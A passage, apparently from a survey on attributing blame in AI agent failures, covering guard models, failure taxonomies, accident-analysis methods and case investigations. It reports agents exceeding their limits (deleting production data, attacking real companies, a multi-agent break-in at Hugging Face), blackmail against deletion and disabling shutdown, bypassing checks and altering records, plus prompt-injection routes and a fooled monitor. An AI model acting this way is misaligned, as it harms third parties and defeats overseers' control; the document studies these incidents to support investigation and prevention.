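Progress advantage has a slightly different problem, because it reflects whatever training rewarded. In one of Oh and colleagues' examples, an agent refused to cancel a flight because the airline's policy did not allow it, and most of the words in its explanation scored well. So steps that follow a rule can score well if training rewarded obedience, but steps that take shortcuts will also score well if training rewarded shortcuts, as some of OpenAI's training did.

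Human labels can mark harm. The −1 label in Fan and colleagues' dataset covers policy violations as well as factual errors, so an annotator could use it when an agent takes a forbidden token. But a single number doesn't distinguish harmful steps from merely useless ones. *AgentBoundary* (2026) separates them by reporting completed work, unsafe behaviour and needless refusals individually.

### Scorers trained on safety labels

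Guard models are the closest thing to a process reward model for harm. They classify each action as safe or unsafe before it runs. *ToolSafe* (2026) defines this task for tool calls, where the guard is given the user's request, the earlier steps and the proposed call, but not what happens afterwards. That makes it useful for judging conduct, because a reader who knows that the PocketOS data disappeared can't easily judge whether the danger was recognisable beforehand. If a guard flags the agent's use of the token at step 4 on the information then available, the danger was recognisable at the time.

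Safety labels also need a rule for choosing the step. *DreamGuard* (2026) uses the "first hazard step", the earliest proposed action that would itself cause a concrete hazard, not merely look unsafe. In the PocketOS run, this is probably the delete call at step 5, three steps after the earliest decisive error. DreamGuard's annotators left a run out of the timing tests if the record did not support a clear choice of step.

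False alarms are the main practical difficulty because they add up over a long run, as they also do when a model reads a record step by step. *StepGuard* (2026) reports that the first version of its guard, which names the unsafe step and gives a reason, was much less accurate on safe examples than on unsafe ones. The developers then trained it further, giving more weight to whichever group it judged less accurately.

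*StepSafe* (2026) uses a model of only 4 billion parameters and reports the best trade-off so far, across five benchmarks, between stopping unsafe actions and letting safe work continue. Its training labels mark a window of steps in which stopping the agent is justified, so annotators don't have to choose one responsible step. For PocketOS, the window might run from the decision to delete to the delete call. Stopping the agent within that window is enough to prevent harm, but a guard can do this well without identifying the step where the trouble began, because the results measure only timely intervention.

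### Explaining a score to an outsider

A bad score from SOAP means that a step's hidden states fit certain statistical patterns poorly and that later steps drew on it. A bad score from StepFinder partly reflects that the step came early. Neither is a reason to think that the agent did anything wrong. If a developer told PocketOS that step 4 had the worst score in the run, and Crane asked what that meant, the developer could add only how often the method had agreed with annotators on other runs.

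*StepGuard* and *StepSafe* produce written explanations of their verdicts. Like any model's explanations, these help an outsider only when they point to a fact that someone can check, such as the token being in a file unrelated to the task.

A predicted value is easier to test because it claims what would happen. If a scorer gives the data a 15 per cent chance of surviving after step 4, an investigator can restore the run to that point, continue it 50 times and count how often the data survives. Zhang treats process reward models, and scores that compare two versions of a model, as proxies until someone has checked them against such continuations. The survey proposes that researchers publish a card with every credit score, stating which step it concerns, which alternative action it assumes and what result would prove it wrong.

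Without such a check, it may be impossible to know even whether a step helped or hurt. Zhang proves this with a small example, which can be pictured as an agent choosing between two servers. The choice depends on something the log doesn't record, and every run succeeds. In one case, server A would have worked on every run, but server B would have worked only on the runs where the agent chose it. In the other case, the servers are reversed. The logs are identical in both cases, although always choosing A is the better policy in the first and the worse one in the second. A scorer that reads only the logs therefore can't distinguish the two cases, however much data it learns from.

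The scores are more useful for choosing which steps to replay. StepFinder's three highest-scoring steps included the marked step in about 60 per cent of the Captain-Agent runs and 30 per cent of the Magentic-One runs. When a run ends in harm, though, the steps to replay should be chosen by a scorer trained on safety labels, because one trained on task progress could rank the theft of a token last.

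## Sorting failures into types

A developer with hundreds of failed runs may care more about which mistakes recur than about which step was responsible in each run. To count mistakes across runs, researchers use a failure taxonomy, a fixed list of failure types with a definition for each. A labeller, either a person or a language model, reads each run and notes which types occur in it.

### Building the list

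The best-known list is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues published in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). They read 150 runs of systems in which several agents work together, described what went wrong in each, and grouped the descriptions into types. Coders then labelled the same runs separately, compared their labels, and rewrote the definitions that had led them to different answers. The final list has 14 types in three groups:

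| Group | Types |
|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task's requirements; disobeying the assigned role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting from the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
| Checking the work | Stopping too early; checking incompletely or not at all; checking incorrectly |

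An earlier workshop version, *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, had 18 types in four groups. The number of types matters because splitting one in two makes each half look rarer, and merging two can put the combined type at the top of a ranking, even though the agents' behavior hasn't changed.

With the list settled, Cemri and colleagues used a language model to label a collection of 1,642 runs from seven systems.

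### How well labellers agree

Two people who label at random will still agree some of the time. Researchers therefore usually report Cohen's kappa, the measure behind most of the agreement scores in earlier sections:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases in which the labellers agree, and p_e is the share in which they would agree by chance. Suppose each of two labellers finds a given type of failure in one run in ten, and they agree on 90 per cent of runs. They would agree on 82 per cent by chance, so κ is only 0.08/0.18, or 0.44.

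MAST's human coders agreed with each other at a κ of 0.88, where κ measures agreement beyond chance. The model labeller matched the experts' labels 94 per cent of the time, with a κ of 0.77. If the model labeller's two figures describe the same yes-or-no labels, chance alone would produce about 74 per cent agreement, because most failure types are absent from most runs.

The agreement score of 0.88 comes from coders who had worked on the definitions together, and newcomers with only the written list might well agree less. Naming the type of failure is also easier than naming the responsible step, since two people can agree that nobody checked the result but disagree about when someone should have checked it.

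Agreement was lower for HORIZON, a list of seven failure types from *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026). On 40 runs, κ was 0.61 between people and 0.84 between people and a model. The model may have been compared with labels that the people had already settled among themselves, so the higher figure doesn't show that it understood the runs better than they did. Forty runs are also few for seven types, some of which are rare.

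Different models can also label the same failures differently. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, reports that three models given the same final responses and correct answers disagreed about the detailed failure types. The models saw only how each run ended, which is weak evidence for deciding what went wrong earlier.

### Where the lists disagree

***TRAIL*** (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) counts individual errors in 148 runs of research and coding tasks. Four annotators marked every error and recorded its location, the evidence for it and its impact. They found 841 errors and sorted them into more than twenty types under three categories: reasoning, planning and coordination, and system execution.

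*Where LLM Agents Fail and How They Can Learn From Failures* (2025) sorts errors by where they occur: in the agent's memory, reflection, planning, or action, or in the surrounding system.

**HORIZON** labels whole failed runs, and one run can have several labels. Wang and colleagues drew partly on failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method in which designers list how each part of a product or process could fail. They collected more than 3,100 runs involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, and made the tasks progressively longer to see how the mix of failures changed.

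**TRACE** (Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues, ICML 2026 workshop) sorts failures by the ability the agent lacked. The paper analyses about 10,000 runs by seven models on four benchmarks. It divides failures into those of planning and action, monitoring, and judging the outcome, and links each type to skills such as keeping track of the current state or following a policy.

| Taxonomy | What it labels | Main division | Size of the collection |
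|---|---|---|---|
| MAST | Types present in a run | Design, coordination, checking | 1,642 runs |
| TRAIL | Each error, with its location | Reasoning, planning, execution | 841 errors in 148 runs |
| *Where LLM Agents Fail* | Errors within a run | Part of the agent | Runs from three benchmarks |
| HORIZON | One or more types per failed run | Seven overlapping types | More than 3,100 runs |
| TRACE | Failures, linked to skills | Planning and action, monitoring, outcome | About 10,000 runs |

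The same mistake can fit very different types, even within one taxonomy. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to change the permissions of all files "except those of mine", and the agent changes them all. In HORIZON, this is an "instruction" failure, a type that covers both unclear requests and misunderstood ones. In MAST, it could be disobeying the task, which is a design problem, or not asking for clarification, which counts as misalignment between agents. A developer would redesign a prompt if they followed the first MAST label, or the communication between agents if they followed the second.

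Some lists have no type for certain mistakes. HORIZON has no type for checking, so a missing check has to be classified as something else, such as a false assumption. MAST leaves out faults outside the agent's reasoning, such as a service that is down or rejects a password, while TRAIL includes them. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) deals with agents that keep their own private information. Three of MAST's types do not arise there because they apply only to agents that share a conversation. MAST also has no type for a failure that can occur in that setting, where an agent never discovers that another agent could have done the job.

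These choices affect which failures look most common. In TRAIL, badly formatted output and ignored instructions account for 353 of the 841 errors (42 per cent). Wang and colleagues found that planning and memory failures dominate in long tasks. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,211 failed runs in which agents discussed a problem over several rounds. In most of these failures, the agents either did not recover from an error or settled on a bad joint decision.

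The tasks contribute to these differences as much as the agents do. Deshpande and colleagues gave their coding agent extra rules, such as limits on the length of its output, to provoke errors, so some of the ignored instructions in TRAIL result from the test's design. Longer tasks also give an agent more to forget, so a rise in memory failures with task length doesn't by itself mean that memory fails more often per step.

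### Types of harm

Taxonomies of harm start from the damage to other people, which none of these lists was made to describe. ATBench, a collection of agent runs for testing safety monitors, labels each unsafe run by where the risk came from, how the agent failed, and what harm resulted. Other safety collections divide runs by the kind of attack. ActBench, for example, records the method of attack and the kind of risky behaviour it aims to cause.

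The PocketOS run looks quite different under the two kinds of taxonomy. Under MAST, three types fit:

- **Disobeying the task's requirements.** The agent had written rules against destructive actions.
- **Not asking for clarification.** It met a credential mismatch and guessed at a remedy. MAST counts this as misalignment between agents, although only one agent was at work.
- **Checking incompletely or not at all.** By its own later explanation, it never verified which environments used the volume.

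All three MAST labels would also fit an agent that ignored an instruction, didn't ask about it, didn't reread its work and so wrote a report in the wrong format. The labels therefore don't distinguish that report from a lost database. They also leave out the token's excessive permissions and Railway's immediate deletion.

A label for each of ATBench's three questions captures the seriousness better. The failure was a destructive action that nobody had authorised, and the harm was lost data and a weekend of disrupted business. The source is harder to name. Nobody attacked the agent, so the risk came from its own plan, from a powerful token in a readable file, or from an interface with no delay on deletions. If the labeller may choose only one source, the count omits the other two. The three labels also omit the order of events, so they can't show whether the agent first went wrong by choosing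 deletion or by taking the token.

HORIZON would probably add "planning error". In one of its database examples, which is close to the PocketOS case, an agent deletes a backup before it has finished moving the data, making recovery impossible. TRAIL has a type for authentication errors, which would apply to step 1, where the agent had only read an error message. A program that reported the first labelled error as the cause would therefore pick a step where the agent did nothing wrong.

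### The same types in successful runs

A type may be common among failures because it is common in all runs. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a study of agents that consult stronger models, applied MAST only to failed runs. Its results can describe those failures, but they can't show whether a type makes failure more likely.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which studies agents that carry out investigations, compares both groups. These are the shares of runs that contained an incorrect check, according to MAST labels:

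| Model | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi-K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

No other type separated failures from successes as clearly. Even so, half of GPT-OSS-120B's successful runs contained the same mistake. Let f be the share of all runs that fail, p_F the share of failed runs with the type, and p_S the share of successful runs with it. The chance that a run with this type failed is:

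P(failure | type) = f × p_F / [ f × p_F + (1 − f) × p_S ]

For GPT-OSS-120B, 65 per cent of runs with an incorrect check fail if half of all runs fail. If only one run in ten fails, that share drops to 17 per cent. Serious harm is presumably much rarer than one run in ten in ordinary use, so a failure type found in nearly every harmful run could still be a poor predictor of harm.

The difference between the two groups is also partly a matter of definition. If an agent approves a wrong answer and submits it, the run counts as a failure and contains an incorrect check, whatever produced the wrong answer. Labellers who know how a run ended may also look harder for mistakes in failed runs. Researchers can reduce this bias by hiding the outcome, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that even a reader who doesn't know the outcome can't tell from a finished record whether something caused the failure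 or merely accompanied it. Researchers have to run a test to find out, such as replaying the run with the suspected cause removed.

### The ActBench reanalysis

Pakhomov and Nijkamp found a clear example of how a count can mislead. ActBench contains 24,000 runs of 300 pairs of tasks. Each pair has a harmless version and one in which someone has planted material intended to make the agent do something unsafe. This material can reach the agent in a reply from a connected service, or through a local source such as a file, stored memory or a tool's description. Pakhomov and Nijkamp asked which route led to the most unsafe actions, and could assign a route to 266 of the pairs.

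| | Service responses | Local sources |
|---|---|---|
| Task pairs | 225 (84.6%) | 41 (15.4%) |
| Attack runs | 13,500 | 2,460 |
| Successful attacks | 7,810 (84.9%) | 1,389 (15.1%) |
| Success rate of attacks | 57.9% | 56.5% |

Service responses make up 84.9 per cent of the count largely because 84.6 per cent of the labelled tasks used that route. The success rates in the last row differ by little more than one percentage point, so the high share is not evidence that service responses are far more dangerous than the other route.

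Pakhomov and Nijkamp also compared the routes after adjusting for the kind of risky behaviour and the method of attack. The odds of a successful attack through service responses were 1.15 times the odds through local sources, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.63 to 2.02. Service responses could therefore be safer than local sources or considerably more dangerous, and the data don't show that the two routes are equal.

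More runs of the same tasks would not settle the question, because the data can hardly separate the effect of the route from that of the attack method. Only one method appeared with both routes, and just 12 of its task pairs used local sources. The tasks also differed in other ways. In the harmless versions, agents failed 13.5 per cent of the service tasks and 8.8 per cent of the local ones.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp tried to compare local sources with service responses using only the runs in which the agent met the planted material, but declared the comparison impossible to evaluate. They could locate the first contact in 96.7 per cent of the service runs but only 69.3 per cent of the local ones, just short of the 70 per cent they had required before looking at the outcomes. In the runs they could count, 65.8 per cent of attacks through local sources succeeded, against 58.5 per cent through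 service responses. This reverses the order found across all runs, but the missing runs could easily account for the reversal.

### What types are good for

Sorting failures into types lets people count many incidents, compare them and search them for patterns, though it does not identify the cause in any one case. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, value studies of failure types because they help developers decide where to add logging, guardrails and human oversight. Developers can make those decisions without knowing which step was decisive in any particular run.

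Patterns can also suggest changes for developers to test. Cemri and colleagues redesigned ChatDev, a system in which agents with different roles write software together. Its success rate rose by 9.4 percentage points with clearer roles and by 15.6 points with a redesign that added more checking. On 32 tasks, those gains amount to three and five more successes, too few to rule out chance. A larger trial could show that such a redesign works, but not that the labels had correctly explained each earlier failure.

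A useful pattern existed before the PocketOS run began, because another Railway customer had already lost a production volume to an immediate deletion. The two incidents may have had nothing else in common, but a list with a type for irreversible actions that take effect without a delay would have grouped them. MAST's types describe what agents do, so they would have given no reason to group the two.

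To estimate how dangerous a type of failure is, someone also has to count the runs in which it occurred and no harm followed. Public catalogues such as the AI Incident Database don't have that number, because they collect harms. A company that keeps its agents' logs could count every run in which an agent took a credential from a file unrelated to its task, then compare how often those runs ended in damage with how often similar runs did.

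## Causes that lie outside the run

The PocketOS agent's choice to delete the volume was decisive, but it doesn't explain why an agent working in staging could reach production data, or why one call also deleted the backups. A better-trained agent would not have helped the other Railway customer who lost a production volume that month, but a delay on deletions would have helped both customers.

A search over steps changes only the agent's actions. The token had the same permissions at step 1 as at step 6, so the search cannot identify them as a cause, however much they mattered. Investigators of plane crashes and hospital accidents faced this difficulty long before AI agents, because the last action of a pilot or nurse is usually the easiest cause to find.

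### How other fields investigate accidents

James Reason, a British psychologist who studied human error, compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Every defence, such as a rule, an alarm or a second check, has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. He distinguished active failures, which are errors by the people operating a system, from latent conditions, which are weaknesses that designers and managers leave in it, sometimes years earlier. In the PocketOS case, the delete call was an active failure, and the token's wide permissions and the API's lack of a delay were latent conditions.

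Adding layers helps less if one fault can defeat several of them. Suppose each of five defences fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, all five fail together once in 100,000 attempts, but if two of them always fail together, all five fail once in 10,000. At PocketOS, a token for the whole account defeated the separation between staging and production and removed any limit on what the agent could delete.

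Ezell and colleagues describe the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which aviation investigators use to sort causes into four levels. The lowest is the unsafe act, such as a skill-based error. Above it are preconditions for the act, then unsafe supervision, then organisational influences. For PocketOS, the unsafe act would be the delete call, and a precondition would be the token stored in a readable file. The upper levels are harder to fill in because HFACS is built around a chain of command, whereas here Crane gave the agent its task, Anysphere built its guardrails, Anthropic trained its model and Railway ran its commands.

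Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a method that copes better with several organisations. Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST) treats an accident as a failure of control. The investigator maps everyone and everything that could have limited the danger, then asks why each control failed to prevent the loss. For the people involved, this includes asking what they knew and why their choices seemed reasonable at the time. Applied to PocketOS, the method would raise questions like these:

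| Control | What happened | What to ask next |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules for the agent | The agent broke them | Did they say what to do when a credential fails? |
| Cursor's guardrails | They let the call through | Did they cover commands sent to another company's API? |
| Token permissions | The token covered the whole account | Why did the narrower choice not stand out? |
| Railway's API | It deleted the volume at once | Why did only the dashboard have a delay? |
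| Volume backups | Crane lost access to them with the volume | Why did they depend on the thing they protected? |

The last three controls (the token, the API and the backups) all worked as Railway had designed them, and the loss came from how they worked together. An investigator looking only for a broken part or a mistaken action would miss this cause.

### The argument over "root causes"

Richard Cook, a physician who studied accidents, argued in 1998 that it is wrong to call one thing the "root cause" of an accident. In his view, a serious accident in a complex system needs several faults, none of which would be enough alone, and people single one out because they want something specific to blame. Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher, has warned that investigators find what they look for. Failure attribution is a clear example, because a method that searches a list of steps will return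 one of those steps.

The usual reply is that an investigation has to stop somewhere, because every cause has earlier causes and a report that traced them all would help nobody. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen observed that analysts tend to stop when they reach a familiar cause with a known cure. Stopping there makes sense if the aim is prevention, because someone can change that cause.

Where people stop looking for causes can depend on what they are able to change. A developer who controls only the agent will tend to stop at the agent's decision to delete, and a cloud provider may stop at the customer's handling of a token. Calling either one the "root cause" hides the choice of where to stop. An investigator can make that choice clear by listing each cause next to the party able to change it and explaining why the search went no further.

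### System, context and cognition

Ezell and colleagues adapted these ideas to AI agents and sorted causes into three groups. **System factors** stay the same wherever people use the agent, and include its training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompt and scaffolding. **Contextual factors** are specific to each use, and include the task, tools and available information. **Cognitive errors** are visible flaws in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. These errors are closest to the harm but arise from the other two groups.

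The word "cognitive" does not imply a human-like mind. Suppose a coding agent is adding payments to a website. It makes an observation error if it overlooks existing code, and an understanding error if it doesn't grasp that subscriptions require repeated billing. It makes a decision error if it builds its own card form when a safer one is available, and an action error if it leaves out the code that handles failed payments.

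The table applies the framework to PocketOS. It treats the reported causes as correct, and the last row is a hypothesis.

| Group | Possible cause | Could a search over steps return it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive: decision | Choosing deletion as the remedy | Yes, step 2 |
| Cognitive: understanding | Assuming that only staging was at risk | Yes, if the record contains the assumption |
| Contextual: information | Volumes with the same name in both environments | Only the step where the agent read the name |
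| Contextual: tools | A token with needless powers, and an API without a delay | No |
| System: scaffolding | Guardrails that did not stop the command | No |
| System: training | Something that made deletion a likely remedy | No |

An investigator can still test some of these causes by replaying the run with different surroundings and the same agent actions. For example, if the token could manage only web domains, the agent could still take it and send the same delete call, but Railway's system would reject the call. The data would survive even though every step up to that point was the same.

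The groups overlap. For example, a reward used in training is part of the system, but it also expresses a task. Ezell and colleagues advise putting a factor in whichever group best helps people find a remedy.

### Looking for causes in training

A cause in training can affect every run of a model, which makes it especially hard to find in any one of them. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues report that the company had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. Someone reading a single flattering conversation could have found the bad reply, but not the combination of changes that made such replies common.

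In July 2026, METR proposed that AI companies log incidents in which agents misbehave and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the investigations. METR had already documented 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against users' intentions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*, METR wants investigators to find out what the agent did, which safeguards were active, and whether it deceived anyone or would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fix would work.

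METR asked for three kinds of access that bear on causes:

- **Running the models.** Investigators could place every model involved in similar situations and see how often the behaviour returns.
- **Searching the training data.** A language model with suitable instructions could look through training runs for similar incidents and count them.
- **Retraining with parts removed.** If a model trained without certain data behaves better, those data contributed to the problem.

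Finding similar behaviour in the training data would not prove that the data caused the incident, because training may have discouraged that behaviour. Retraining tests this directly, just as step ablation tests part of a run, but takes far more computation. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggested narrower ones to establish the basic facts sooner.

### Testing a supposed motive

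The remedy for a harmful action depends partly on why the agent took it. If an agent deletes monitoring code because it misunderstood the task, a filter that holds destructive commands for approval may be enough, but an agent trying to escape oversight might work around the filter. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* calls investigating such motives "model forensics". It classes a bad action as misalignment if the model knew the action went against the user's intent, and as a mistake if the model caused harm without realising it.

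The essay lists ten cases of alarming behaviour for which researchers later found a more benign explanation. In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results in place of defamatory articles about Anthropic, which looked like deception. The model had treated the articles as a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in outside text, and its training had taught it to ignore such attacks. In another case, models disabled a shutdown mechanism while solving maths problems, but stopped when researchers made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over the maths.

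Hopman and colleagues studied a test in which Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who threatened to delete it. The prompt included an instruction to consider what the situation implied for the model's ability to keep pursuing its goals. Removing that instruction lowered the blackmail rate from 86 to 18 per cent. The instruction was therefore a strong contributing factor, but it does not explain the blackmail that occurred without it.

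These ten cases are illustrative, not a random sample, so they can't show how often alarming behaviour is harmless. The line between the two categories is also less clear than the definitions suggest. One of the ten "benign" explanations is that Claude Mythos Preview was too eager to finish its tasks and gave too little weight to the risks, but Anthropic later counted reckless actions by the same model as a form of misalignment.

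To test a motive, an investigator works out what behaviour it would produce and then varies the scenario. The essay's main example is Kimi K2 Thinking, which had to make a small change to a software library. A check blocked the change because of existing errors in the code. In 13 per cent of runs, the model bypassed the check, against its instructions, and left the errors unfixed. In its written reasoning, it complained about the amount of work.

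The model cheated less often when there were fewer errors to fix, as expected if its motive was to avoid work. It never advised another person to leave the errors alone, which it should sometimes have done if it had misunderstood the instructions. The researchers also let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. A model hiding its conduct should choose a narrow review more often after cheating, but this one did not. The researchers concluded that the laziness was real and found no substantial evidence of misalignment, though they added that the model might have recognised the test or found it confusing.

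An investigator could test the PocketOS agent in a similar way. If the agent deleted the volume because it thought this would affect only staging, a clear note that production used the volume should prevent the deletion. If it was mainly trying to get past an obstacle, giving it a working credential should lower the deletion rate. The agent may have had both reasons, so the investigator should try each change alone and then both together.

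### Claude's attacks on real companies

Anthropic had to consider motive after finding that its Claude models had attacked real companies during security tests. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The review found three incidents across six runs. Each test asked Claude to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompt stated that there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left a connection open.

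In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed within about an hour. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the company was real.

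Anthropic described the incidents in July as closer to a failure of the test set-up than of alignment. The models had false information, and they wrote in their reasoning that the systems around them were simulated. On this account, the main remedy was to secure the test environment.

In September, Anthropic revised that judgement. It had found a fourth incident that its first review had missed. A search of about 481 million transcripts turned up no others as severe. Anthropic had also run experiments on the original transcripts, and concluded that it should not have relied on what Claude said about its beliefs. The models had reasoned in a biased way about whether their targets were real, and had been recklessly willing to continue.

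The evidence was strongest for Mythos 5. Researchers showed the outputs of its tool calls, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model, which judged that 79 per cent came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion about 1 per cent of the time. The researchers then restored the transcript to the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package, and added stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of continuations in which the model acknowledged that the internet might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but its rate of acting outside the test environment stayed at about 45 per cent.

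A false belief that the internet was simulated therefore can't fully explain what the model did. The model did avoid the original route when the record included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet, but in 22 per cent of continuations it looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead.

The same kind of test gave a different result for Opus 4.7, which had recognised that its target was real but assumed that the exercise included it. Adding evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the share of continuations that touched the site from about 69 to 23 per cent, and a direct note from the operator cut it to zero. Making this model check its authorisation would be the more useful remedy.

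The research model may have stopped largely by luck, although its decision looked reassuring in July. When researchers reran it from the point where it had stopped, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of continuations.

### Dividing the causes between model and set-up

The open connection was a cause of all four incidents, since none of the attacks could have reached a real company without it. The set-up also contributed in other ways. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but a fault in the harness made the command fail. The model tried to end the task seven more times and attacked outside systems between attempts.

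In another of the incidents, a working way to end the task might have made a difference. When researchers gave the research model a command for ending an impossible task, it used the command every time within four turns of finding that its target was gone. The original set-up lacked a working exit, but this led to harm only because the model kept looking for targets when it couldn't finish.

The choice of model also made a difference. Anthropic built a simulated version of the test in which the only solution was out of bounds. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The exact rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the models were right when they called the environment simulated. But they do show that different models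 can cause very different amounts of harm in a similar set-up.

So the but-for test assigns causes to both sides, and the experiments give no reason to assume that a larger share for one means a smaller share for the other. The two can also interact. When Anthropic tested whether one of its monitoring systems would have caught the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, compared with about 50 per cent when it ran without the model's written reasoning. The argument that everything was simulated had misled the monitor too, so one fault can open holes in two of Reason's layers.

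Anthropic then looked in training for the origin of the biased reasoning, much as METR had proposed. In about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that the environment was simulated. These episodes were concentrated in computer tasks whose intended solution was unavailable. But the behaviour became less common as training went on, so the search did not show that training had rewarded it.

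Retraining pointed more clearly to a possible cause. When training Mythos 5, Anthropic had removed some exercises that rewarded a model for accepting that a task was impossible. It later trained an alternative from the same intermediate version as the released model, using a broader set of such exercises, and compared the two. On a 1-to-10 scale where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the intermediate version averaged about 5.2, the released model 4.1 and the alternative 2.8. The released model's training had also begun to penalise unnecessary clarifying questions, so the missing exercises may not account for the whole difference.

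Anthropic found no single root cause, but it now considers removing the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour. Searching the training data for similar misconduct could not have revealed this cause, because the exercises were missing from the data.

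## How the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was investigated

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, both companies and a team of outside researchers published separate accounts. The attack is a hard case for any definition of the responsible step because more than a thousand agents were involved and people at OpenAI made several of the decisions that led to it.

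In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could attack software. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they began using a shared service that supplied software packages as a message board. They also reached the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. Around 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

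Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI identified the attacker from its own records alone. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that it did not know which model was behind the attack. Three days later, OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems. It found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. According to the software developer Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI learned that it was responsible when Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them.

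### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked in OpenAI's offices on three visits of two days each, between 30 July and 16 August. They had agreed on seven questions with OpenAI:

1. Which models took part, and was anyone already using them?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What were their key actions, in order?
4. What reasoning did they give, and how did it change?
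5. Did they try to conceal what they did?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the benchmark contribute to their behaviour?

The first six questions resemble ones METR had proposed for investigations in general, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's response, or how the behaviour arose in training. It therefore focused mainly on what the agents did and the reasons they gave, and only the last question was directly about a cause outside the agents.

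OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more. To find out how much was missing, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked in the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the investigators could match only three of these to an agent. OpenAI later searched the same transcripts in more detail and matched six. It also repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. It then provided a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that used the board.

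The investigators repeated the test on another 100 messages once they had about 1,300 transcripts. They found the exact action that had written 93 of the messages and the likely author of six more. Any investigation with an independent record of messages could use this check. It mattered here because the larger set of transcripts changed the findings. The investigators did not discover until their third visit that agents had altered parts of the record, which an earlier search for deception had missed. They also learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a project phase, was an agent's name.

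The investigators traced messages to their readers as well as their authors, which let them follow instructions from one agent to another. In a random sample of 30 runs, nine of the agents had received work that traced back to a single coordinating agent. The investigators also used a model to rate, from 1 to 5, how much each message changed what its reader did next. They squared the scores to give influential messages more weight. On the afternoon of 11 July, about 60 per cent of the messages and files concerned the attack, compared with about 90 per cent of the messages rated most important.

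These scores come from reading, so they can't show what an agent would have done without the message. An agent that joined in just after reading a call for help may have been about to join anyway. Step ablation could test this, but OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the attack.

To estimate the missing times of actions, the investigators found moments when an agent had seen the time, such as in a website's reply, and filled in the times between them. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8 per cent of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was off by about nine hours, so a claim that one agent acted just before another still needs to be checked separately.

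### AI models as investigators

The board's main storage area held about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files, and agents had sent more than 70,000 complete messages and files. Three people could not read all this in six days, so they had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol search every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as evading security checks or considering whether to alert a human. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, using about $400,000 of model access.

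The analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository with a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.

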